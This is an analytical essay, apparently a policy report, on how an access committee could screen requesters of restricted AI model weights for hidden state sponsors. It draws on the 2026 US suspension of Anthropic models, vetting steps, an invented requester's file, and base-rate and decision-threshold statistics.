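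Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Just Security's legal analysis, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, explains that Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

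The order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, rather than by a suspicious customer. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic thought the finding minor and said other public models could find the same flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by another law firm, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

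Anthropic could have complied by blocking only foreign nationals if it had been able to identify them. But it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended access for all users. By its own count, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

Even a passport scan from every account holder would not have identified every user. Greenberg Traurig points out that many people use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or automated system that their employer has built. If a bank built Claude into software that 5,000 employees use, Anthropic would receive the bank's requests, but only the bank would know which employee was behind each one and that person's nationality. Anthropic would have to rely on the bank to block the right people, much as a committee relies on a university to vouch for its staff.

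On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, which the company described as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce can still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

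Anthropic and the government settled the matter without solving the problem of how to determine users' nationality. Anthropic trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. HSF Kramer noted that the company also changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The change would let Anthropic ask users for this information, but the company would still need a way to check their answers.

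The shutdown cut off every user, including American customers and companies in allied countries. One of those companies, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, went to court, alleging that losing the models had significantly harmed its business. The government was not trying to find hidden sponsors, but as a screen for them, the shutdown missed none and wrongly blocked every innocent user.

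### Nationality is the easier thing to check

Governments record people's nationality and issue documents that prove it. Most people know their own nationality, and it seldom changes. A bank opening an account can check a passport in minutes. Such checks can fail, as they did when Mikhail Mikushin, a Russian, worked in Tromsø posing as a Brazilian, but that kind of deception takes years of preparation and usually a state's help.

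Nationality can be checked against a passport, but no official document shows whether a person has a hidden sponsor, such as a military funder. The arrangement may be a private contract that started last month. A developer that cannot establish its users' nationality should therefore expect much more trouble detecting hidden sponsors.

Even so, Anthropic failed in June partly because it had only an hour and a half to sort a very large number of people, most of whom it had never asked about their nationality. A committee with 200 applicants a year could check every passport, which would help with export licences but reveal almost nothing about who was paying the applicants. Just Security argues for vetting AI companies' foreign staff by their contacts and conduct, with the government's help, instead of excluding them by nationality.

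### Ownership rules and disguised accounts

Anthropic had already tried to exclude some customers based on who owned them. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. Before that, a Chinese company could get around its regional restrictions by buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Anthropic argued that governments in such countries can compel the companies they control to share data or help their intelligence services.

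The rule resembles the Commerce Department's suspended Affiliates Rule, but a private company sets it as a condition of sale, and it depends on the owner's home country rather than on whether the owner is on a list. It works well for screening companies because they have shareholders, who are listed in a public register in many countries. A percentage also gives a clear answer once the developer has the facts.

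Anthropic's ownership rule is of little use to a committee assessing an individual requester, because it covers who owns the requester's employer and not the requester's own ties. A materials scientist at a British university who had a private contract with a Chinese missile institute would pass, because no Chinese company owns any part of the university. A software engineer at the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company would fail, even if he had no contact with any government. The rule may still be sensible for Anthropic, whose concern is that the parent company could come under pressure, whatever the engineer intends.

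People can also get round the rule by hiding who the customer is. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese AI companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts, some of them through services that resell access, to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks with the Americans that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but that defence does not address whether anyone opened accounts under false names.

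These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, and outsiders cannot easily check them. If they are broadly right, they show that a determined organisation can obtain many accounts from a developer that has banned it. They also show one advantage of hosted access. A disguised account has to keep sending requests, so the developer can compare its behaviour with other accounts' and close the whole group.

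### Trusted partners chosen with the White House

The US government has begun to help choose early users of the most capable new models. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could show the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to anyone else, and could "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

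Accounts differ on who decides which customers get access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group on 26 June, O'Brien reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could still have left the final choice to OpenAI. OpenAI also said that it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, and the administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later.

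In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models. In the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. The two statements may both be true, since the official was talking about releases and the sources about customers. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, took the report to mean that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now need government approval.

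The known criteria for choosing partners concern the work they do. Early access under the order is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better defensive tools. The first organisations to regain Mythos were American and worked in those areas. Officials have not said publicly whether they also check a partner's owners, funders or staff. They may well do so, but an access committee cannot copy those checks without knowing what they are.

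De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access by early August. She objects that they got it without published eligibility criteria, and that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. She also wants developers to get written reasons for a restriction and be able to appeal to another authority. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

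Other critics worry about political favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration secretly giving early access to the Republican National Committee and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary program was an involuntary system of preapproval. None of them showed that the government had refused a partner for political reasons, which would be hard to show without a published list or criteria.

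CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The companies taking part, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

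A committee may reasonably keep some of this secret. If it publishes every sign it looks for, a front institution can arrange its website and publications accordingly. De Mooy answers that export controls have for decades combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods. An access committee could similarly announce that it refuses requesters with undisclosed military sponsors, and explain how to appeal, without revealing which databases it searches.

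The framework would not replace the committee's work. It applies to models that pass a threshold for cyber capabilities, so it presumably would not cover a model of protein structure. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also excludes open models. It is unclear whether that exemption covers weights that only approved researchers can download.

### Online accounts and small pools of applicants

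The evidence from the June shutdown and the reports of disguised accounts concerns services with huge numbers of users. Developers accept most users with few questions, because asking more would be slow and expensive and would drive customers away. They rely on monitoring users and cutting them off when necessary, which Meta could not do once it had sent out LLaMA.

Project Glasswing is a closer comparison for a committee releasing weights. Its American partners regained access to Mythos several days before the public got Fable. One likely reason is that officials could check a short list of organisations they already knew, although they may also have prioritised those defending important networks. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended. It had earlier planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according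 to Axios, so even this restricted program was becoming harder to check.

Approving an organisation also does not settle which of its staff will use the model. A genuine utility company may employ an engineer with a second contract abroad. Once a committee has sent out the weights, it has to trust the organisation to notice such contracts.

A committee with a few hundred applicants has time to read each person's papers, write to the university and ask who is paying for the work. Anthropic did not have that time. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind appears to have published how many requesters it refused over a hidden affiliation, or how many it later found it had missed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well the two companies' forms screened for sponsors.

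## What could a committee check, and what would each check catch?

Research security offices and developers of biological models already use most of the checks an access committee would need, but nobody appears to have published a review process designed to find hidden sponsors among people who request weights. It makes sense to do the quickest checks first, and to question the requester only when the committee has evidence to compare with her answers. The times in the table are rough estimates.

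| Step | Evidence | Hidden tie it could reveal | Innocent explanation for the same signal | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | Identity document, video call, work email | An invented person or a false nationality | A changed surname, or a name spelled differently in another alphabet | Minutes |
| Confirm that the institution exists and does relevant work | Public registers, local-language web pages, staff publications | A front institution, or a military parent behind a civilian name | A new, merged or poorly funded institute | An hour, or days in an unfamiliar language |
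| Match names against lists | Government lists and ASPI's tracker | An employer or funder that somebody has already identified | Another body with the same name, or a civilian department of a listed university | Minutes, plus time to resolve near matches |
| Compare the form with publications | Affiliations and funding acknowledgements in recent papers | An undeclared post or grant | A post that has ended, a co-author's grant, or a journal's mistake | An afternoon |
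| Contact the institution independently | A department head or research office | A job or project that does not exist | An office that does not discuss its staff | An hour, plus days of waiting |
| Put discrepancies to the requester | Her explanation and supporting documents | A tie she admits when asked, or an account that documents contradict | A lapse of memory or a misread question | Two hours, plus a week or more of waiting |
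| Decide | The whole file, read by two people | A pattern that no single check revealed | Several unrelated oddities | An hour |

If the first four steps took six hours per request, 200 requests a year would take 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of a full-time job. Carter and Butchello warn that even simple registration could be hard to sustain for developers with little money or high staff turnover. They favour shared platforms that check users on behalf of many developers. Approving eminent scientists without a review would save time but would be risky, since Charles Lieber was a Harvard professor when he made the false statements that led to his conviction.

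None of the seven steps can reliably reveal a private contract that appears in no publication and that the requester's employer knows nothing about.

### One requester's file

Mira Tolan, an invented requester, is a postdoctoral researcher in structural biology who joined a European university 18 months ago. She wants the weights of a restricted model that designs proteins. Her CV says she previously spent three years in her home country at the Institute of Molecular Systems, which nobody on the committee has heard of. The form asked for all current posts and funders, and she named only her university and a national science foundation.

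The committee can easily confirm her identity. Her passport matches the person on the video call. Some of her papers spell her surname differently, but her ORCID record, a public identifier that links researchers to their publications, includes both spellings. These checks don't show the committee who pays her.

The institute takes longer to check. It matches no screening list, and its website has not changed in four years, which could mean that it was a front or had no money for a website. A committee member who reads the language finds that the science ministry merged the institute into a larger research centre four years ago, and that staff kept using the old name. They published steadily on enzymes that break down pesticides. Armies are interested in related enzymes, which might protect soldiers from nerve agents. The public register names the founding ministry but no later funders, so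 the institute was real but may have received military money.

One of Tolan's nine papers, published ten months ago, lists a second affiliation for her, with a materials laboratory at a technical university in her home country. Its acknowledgments identify a funder only by initials and a grant number. The committee goes back to the lists and finds the university on one of them because of its rocket research. The journal received the manuscript 20 months ago, before Tolan moved to Europe, so the affiliation may have been out of date when the paper appeared. But the laboratory's undated staff page still includes her name.

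The committee finds her head of department in the European university's directory instead of using a contact she supplied. To avoid damaging her reputation, it asks only whether she works there, whether the project exists, and whether she has other posts. The head confirms the job and the project, and knows of no other post. His not knowing of one does not count against her, since NIH found that universities often did not know about their scientists' foreign ties. The committee decides not to write to the technical university, because officials in some countries might make trouble for a scientist who attracts questions from a foreign company.

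The committee then shows Tolan the paper and the staff page. She replies that she used the laboratory's electron microscope for four months, and that the university gave her an honorary post so she could enter the building. She says that she did not list the post as current because it ended when she left, and that the grant belonged to a co-author. Her appointment letter confirms the honorary title and start date but gives no end date.

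### Two ways to read it

Tolan may have just borrowed a microscope. Laboratories let their staff pages go out of date, and a co-author's grant is weak evidence of how Tolan herself was funded. If the post ended when she says it did, she answered the form correctly.

The same documents would fit a researcher who still works for the laboratory. Her title at a university that does rocket research was never formally ended, and the committee cannot identify who funds her co-author. Her earlier field has military uses, and the model she wants could help with that work. Her account might accurately describe how the relationship began but leave out what it later became.

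A single four-month visit could have produced the second affiliation, the list match, the staff page and the missing entry on the form, so the committee should be careful about counting them as four separate warning signs. The committee would learn more by identifying the funder, perhaps from an earlier paper in which the co-author gave the funder's full name. If the funder is a civilian science foundation, there is much less reason to suspect Tolan. If it is a defence ministry, she may still have known nothing about the money, but the committee would have a specific question to ask her.

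A second person should read the file without seeing the first reader's recommendation. GAO examined how five federal agencies guard against discrimination when they review foreign influence. It looked for safeguards including several levels of review, transparent processes, staff training and the use of demographic data, and found that the agencies had adopted them to varying degrees. A committee could easily have two readers and publish its criteria. Demographic data would be less useful at first, because with 200 requests a year it could take a long time to tell bias from chance. Requesters would also need a way to appeal.

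### Why a legitimacy check would approve her

Carter and Butchello's January 2026 framework for NTI is the closest existing model for such a review. It sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels, and each level adds checks to those of the level below.

Anyone may download a level 1 tool, such as a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. To receive the weights of a level 2 tool, users need a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools. Level 3 requires firmer proof of identity, such as a government document or a video call, and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. Level 4 includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data. At this level, the host also verifies the project,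 for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

Carter and Butchello drew on the customer checks used by companies that make DNA to order. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies often go further than level 4 and ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

Tolan would probably pass level 4. She has a confirmed identity, nine papers, a civilian grant and a head of department who knows her project. The checks establish that a user is a real scientist with a real project, which suits the framework's aim of preventing biological misuse. Carter and Butchello did not design them to find state sponsors, and a scientist with a military employer can satisfy all of them. Hu Xiaoxiang, the doctoral student Norway expelled, had a university place, a supervisor, published papers and support from a Norwegian government grant.

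With little extra work, a committee that already collects these documents could also check them for second affiliations and the source of the grant.

### Asking about contacts instead of nationality

The July 2026 Just Security analysis by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel deals more directly with people who might pass technology to a foreign government. It discusses foreign employees of AI companies, but a committee could adapt its approach to outside researchers.

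One recommended test comes from US arms-export rules. Under an exemption added by the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), employees of approved foreign companies are not barred from controlled technical data solely because they hold another country's citizenship. Unless the host government has cleared these employees, the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, ongoing business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests an employee might divert the data.

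The committee would ask Tolan whether she still visits the laboratory, whether anyone there pays her, and whether she has agreed to go back. These questions cover her present ties, whereas her publications mostly record past ones. But the committee would still depend on her answers. The test is also broad. If it covered her home country, visiting her parents every summer and phoning former colleagues would count as contacts too. Many immigrants would therefore fail a test that is supposed to avoid judging them by nationality. A committee could reduce this problem by asking only about institutions and money.

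Khawam and Schnabel would also match the scrutiny to the harm an employee could do. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of the relevant lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons or cyber capabilities would face a review of their contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the most rigorous vetting. For the most sensitive roles, a company could borrow from the government's security clearance guidelines, using a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks, and attention to matters such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

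An approved requester would hold the weights and could remove the safeguards, which are the two things that put an employee in the last group. Vetting every requester as if for a security clearance would be excessive for a protein model of moderate risk, and few academics would answer questions about their debts to download one. If a model is dangerous enough to justify those questions, it is probably better not to send out the weights at all.

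### What government help could add

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting and the sharing of threat intelligence.

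Khawam and Schnabel think government vetting could ease a conflict with state employment law. In California, an employer that orders certain background reports from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

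An agency might recognise the initials of the funder in Tolan's paper, or know that the materials laboratory works for a defence ministry. Either would help the committee with a question it could not answer from public sources. But if the agency had no objection, the committee would not know whether the agency had looked closely or had no information about her. If the agency advised refusal without giving a reason, Tolan could not correct a mistake.

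The memorandum does not mention outside researchers who request weights. It is meant to protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", so a university that shares a specialised protein model might not qualify. Threat intelligence could be more useful to a committee than vetting individuals, because a confidential list of cover names would help with every request. With such a list, the committee would also not have to send requesters' names to an intelligence agency, a practice that could deter innocent people from applying. One of Carter and Butchello's project participants raised the related concern that some international users could find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government.

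### Screening by software

Software can do much of the list matching and publication comparison, and US agencies have begun to use it. The Transportation Department uses AI to look for links between research grant applicants and potential adversaries (Graham, 2026, *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*). The Pentagon plans to use AI to screen the academics it funds, after an inspector general found that two employees were too few to vet 27,000 research awards (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*).

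Five federal agencies examined more than 28,000 small-business proposals in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and flagged more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research*, which describes a review by Congress's auditors. At that rate, about six flags per 100 proposals, a committee that receives 200 requests a year would have about 12 flags to resolve, though companies seeking grants may differ a great deal from scientists seeking weights.

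These counts cover possible risks and do not show how many were real. None of the agencies appears to have published an accuracy figure for its screening tools. To calculate one, an agency would have to investigate both the flagged applicants and a sample of those the software cleared, because any missed cases would be in the cleared group.

In Tolan's case, a program could find the second affiliation in seconds and save the committee much of an afternoon. But it could also mistake the paper's publication date for the date of the tie and report that she now works for a listed university. Experts told Sternstein that software that gets the timing and nature of research partnerships wrong may obscure real espionage. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the Pentagon agency that screens people for security clearances, called automated tools extremely useful for large datasets but said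 they were "for decision support", with human analysts judging context and intent. A committee could follow that advice by having someone read the original document behind each flag before contacting anybody.

### Alternatives to sending the weights

The committee can still offer Tolan something less than the weights even if it never identifies the funder and the laboratory does not answer her request for a letter confirming when her post ended.

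With hosted access, the developer could watch Tolan's requests for unusual patterns and close her account if new evidence appeared. Under NTI's framework, a user with hosted access to a level 4 tool needs to pass only the level 3 checks. Some hosted services let users adapt a model with their own data without seeing the weights. But Tolan could not study how the model works internally or rebuild parts of it, and she might be unable to use data that her university forbids her to upload. If she had a military sponsor, she could still pass on every protein design she obtained.

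A supervised computing environment gives researchers more freedom. They log in to computers the developer controls, where they can examine the weights but not export them. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the controls this would need, including isolated hardware, recorded sessions, personnel screening, and login credentials that expire automatically. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their paper concerns outside evaluators of closed models, but much of its advice would also suit Tolan's case.

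Such an environment would allow much of the internal analysis that hosted access prevents. It could still rule out long training runs on her university's computers, or experiments in which the model has to control laboratory equipment directly. Someone must also pay for the computing and read the session records. Hurel and colleagues warn that restricted access can make evaluators' findings less reliable, which could also be true for other researchers. They also rate the risk of model theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals and medium when they can only send queries, so the environment would need effective controls.

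The developer could give Tolan a smaller model to keep. EvolutionaryScale does something similar with ESM3, a biological model: it offers hosted access to the full model and openly releases a smaller version for academic research. This protects the capabilities that only the full model has. Tolan could develop her methods and teach students with the smaller model, but she could not reproduce results that depend on the full one, and what she learned about one might not hold for the other. The developer could not take the smaller model back, so it would have to be safe for her to keep even if the troubling reading were correct. If she only wanted to review the developer's methods for a journal, the source code without any weights might be enough.

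Delay keeps the weights safe for the time being, and it makes most sense when a particular document could settle the matter. The committee should tell Tolan which document it needs and when it will decide, because an open-ended delay would amount to a refusal without a reason. A permanent professor might be able to wait six months, but a postdoc with a year left on her contract could lose the project. The committee could give her hosted access in the meantime, then send the weights if the letter arrives and the funder turns out to be civilian.

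## How many innocent requesters would be flagged for each one caught?

The committee's suspicion of Mira Tolan, the invented requester with an honorary title at a listed university, should depend partly on how common hidden sponsorship is. Her second affiliation is alarming if one requester in three has a hidden sponsor, but her story about the microscope is probably true if only one in a thousand does.

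Doctors face the same problem when they test for a rare disease, and a screening committee can use their terms. The sensitivity of a check is the share of requesters with hidden sponsors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent requesters that it clears. A committee reviewing a flagged file needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged requesters who have a hidden sponsor. That value depends on the base rate as well as on the check's sensitivity and specificity.

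### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people request a model's weights and 10 of them have hidden sponsorship. Suppose the committee's check has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. These numbers are illustrative assumptions.

The check flags 8 of the 10, but it also flags 2% of the 9,990 innocent requesters, or about 200 people. Of the about 208 flags, under 4% are correct. The check flags about 25 innocent people for each requester it catches.

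Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any numbers. Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity to get the correct flags as a share of all requesters: 0.1% × 80% = 0.08%. Then multiply the innocent share by the false positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity, to get the wrong flags: 99.9% × 2% = about 2%. The positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

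0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 2.00) = about 3.8%

If 100 of the 10,000 requesters had hidden sponsorship, the same check would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 198 innocent people. About 29% of its flags would be correct, with about two and a half innocent people flagged for each person caught. The check is as accurate as before, but this ratio is better because more of the requesters have hidden sponsorship.

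Nobody knows which of these base rates is closer to the truth. Digital Science's 2% figure cannot be used to decide between them, because it measures published affiliations, not hidden sponsors.

At the lower base rate, a flag still raises the chance of a hidden sponsor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 26. But a committee with 200 requests a year would average one hidden case every five years and wrongly flag about four people every year. Its reviewers could work for years without seeing a correct flag, and they might stop taking flags seriously.

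### What a second review adds

Suppose a reviewer then examines all 208 flagged files more closely, keeping 75% of the true cases and clearing 95% of the innocent ones. That leaves 6 true cases and about 10 innocent people, so roughly 38% of the remaining flags are right. The committee has missed 4 of the original 10 true cases, 2 at each stage.

This result depends on the reviewer clearing 95% of the innocent people whom the first check flagged. These people are harder to clear than ordinary requesters because something in their records looked wrong. For example, the Pentagon's list mixes up the names of two universities in Xi'an. Software would flag a scientist from the unlisted university, and a reviewer who consulted the same list would find the same match.

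*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula for the rate at which two tests both wrongly flag an animal. It is the product of their separate rates plus a covariance, which measures how much their errors tend to coincide. If the committee's two stages err independently, the combined rate is 2% × 5% = 0.1%, or 10 people. A covariance of 0.9 percentage points would raise it to 1%, or 100 people. The committee would then have 6 true cases among 106 flags, hardly better than before the second review.

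If the true cases caught by the first check are also the easiest for the reviewer to recognise, the second review will lose fewer of them, but the committee would gain less from re-examining the people who passed the first check. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. A convincing website and real publications might get a front institution past both stages.

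The committee can reduce shared errors by using different evidence at each stage. If software matched a name to a list, the reviewer would learn more by identifying the funder or contacting the department than by checking the list again.

### The polygraph precedent

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. It examined whether government laboratories and security agencies should use lie detectors to screen their staff.

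The council imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen liar a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, of whom 8 would be spies and 1,598 would be loyal employees. If examiners required a more suspicious score to fail someone, only 41 people would fail, including 2 spies, and the other 8 spies would pass.

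The council thought even this was optimistic, because real polygraph screening was unlikely to reach an index of 0.90. The check in the example above catches as many people as the more suspicious polygraph setting and wrongly flags only an eighth as many, but a real affiliation check could easily be worse.

The National Research Council also found that the number of innocent people flagged per spy caught depends much more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or how strict its threshold is. That number is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is a spy than when half are. A polygraph that seems useful for questioning two suspects can therefore be nearly useless for screening a laboratory's staff.

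The council concluded that the polygraph gave the Energy Department an "unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal staff and missing too many spies. In October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The council still thought polygraphs probably deterred some people and led others to confess. Questions on a request form might have similar effects, even if the check behind them is poor.

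It raised equal concern about people who passed, because officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion. In the example above, about 1 in 4,900 requesters who pass the first check has a hidden sponsor. That rate is reassuring, but it is low mostly because hidden sponsors were rare to begin with.

An access committee can check the people it flags more closely than a polygraph examiner can, by asking for a contract or finding out who paid for a grant. The council knew of no more accurate test to give people who failed a polygraph. But a sponsor who knows what the committee checks can prepare for it.

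### How a committee could measure its own errors

No published study appears to have measured the sensitivity or specificity of screening for hidden affiliations. NIH's 86% is neither, because it comes from cases NIH had already selected. The Canadian government has published counts from a two-stage review of research grants with private partners. Between July 2021 and July 2022, officials referred 48 of 1,158 applications to national security agencies and refused funding to 32 of them. The counts do not show how many of the 32 refusals were mistakes or how many of the 1,110 unreferred applications were risky.

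The closest thing to a measured error rate is for the narrower task of linking the addresses printed on research papers to institutions. OpenAlex, an open database of papers, does this with software. *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that for most academic institutions more than 98% of OpenAlex's links are correct, and that the software finds more than 90% of the links it should. It also examines about 2.5 million address strings that OpenAlex had linked to 192 organisations on government watch lists, and identifies 6,191 that belonged to other organisations. One belonged to a Japanese engineering company that the software had matched to a Chinese organisation on the Entity List because their names were similar.

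That is only about 0.25% of the strings, although OpenAlex was looking for one kind of mistake. The software seems good at reading an affiliation printed on a paper, but it cannot find one that the author left out.

A committee could estimate its false positive rate fairly easily. If hidden sponsors are rare, almost everyone it screens is innocent, so the share of all requesters it flags is close to the share of innocent requesters it flags. In the first example, the check flags 2.08% of all requesters and 2% of innocent ones.

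Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the missed cases are among the people the committee cleared. The committee could ask new reviewers to re-review a random sample of old files without telling them the original decisions. This would show how often reviewers disagree, and might reveal innocent people whom the committee had refused. But if 1 in 4,900 cleared requesters has a hidden sponsor, a sample of 500 cleared files would probably not include one.

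Planted test cases avoid this problem because the testers know the right answers. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how investigators applied for radioactive-materials licences in the names of three invented companies and obtained one. Researchers have also used aliases to email thousands of requests to firms that set up shell companies. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that 48% of the replies did not demand proper identification.

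An access committee could plant 50 requests with hidden sponsors among its real ones. If reviewers flagged 40, the best estimate of their sensitivity would be 80%, though the true figure could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Inventing a scientist with a believable publication record would be difficult, and putting false papers into journals would be wrong. It might be easier to use the files of real requesters who have declared a second post, with their permission. The committee would delete the declaration from a copy of each file and see whether a new reviewer found the post. Neither method can test for a kind of cover that the testers have not thought of.

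An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose the check wrongly flags 10% of the 1,000 innocent requesters whose languages no reviewer reads, and about 1% of the other 8,990. Its specificity is still 98% overall, but about half of the people wrongly flagged come from the first group, which makes up only a tenth of innocent requesters.

One way to look for such bias is to compare how often flags turn out to be right in each group, since people flagged on weaker evidence should be innocent more often. GAO made a similar comparison using NIH's allegations. Asian scientists faced a larger share of the allegations, but the rate at which allegations ended in a serious violation showed no statistically significant difference between races. This is somewhat reassuring about NIH's outcomes, but it is not an independent test, because NIH itself decided which allegations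 to pursue and which violations were serious.

### When is a suspicion strong enough to refuse?

A committee can refuse to release the weights without being sure that the requester has a hidden sponsor. It has to decide whether a wrongful refusal or a wrongful release would be worse, and how likely each one is. Let p be the probability that the requester has a hidden sponsor, C1 the harm from a wrongful refusal, and C2 the harm from a wrongful release.

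A refusal is wrong if the requester is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. A release is wrong if she has a hidden sponsor, so its expected cost is p × C2. Refusing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides and dividing by C1 + C2 gives the threshold:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses this formula to decide when software should label a record as positive. Doctors have an equivalent rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Under the version in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor treats the patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with C1 and B with C2 gives the committee's formula.

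If a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or just under 2%. The next table applies several ratios of this kind to the example with 10 hidden sponsors. After the second review, hidden sponsors make up about 38% of the 16 people still flagged, 1% of the 192 whom the reviewer cleared, and 0.02% of those the first check never flagged.

| Cost of a wrongful release, in wrongful refusals | Refuse above | Whom the committee would refuse |
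|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Nobody |
| 5 | 17% | The 16 still flagged after the second review |
| 50 | 2% | The same 16 |
| 500 | 0.2% | All 208 flagged by the first check |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | All 10,000 |

A 2% threshold can justify withholding a file but not accusing anyone, because 49 in 50 people whose probability is exactly 2% are innocent. Criminal courts require far more certainty because they treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* shows that if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad, the same reasoning puts the threshold at 90%.

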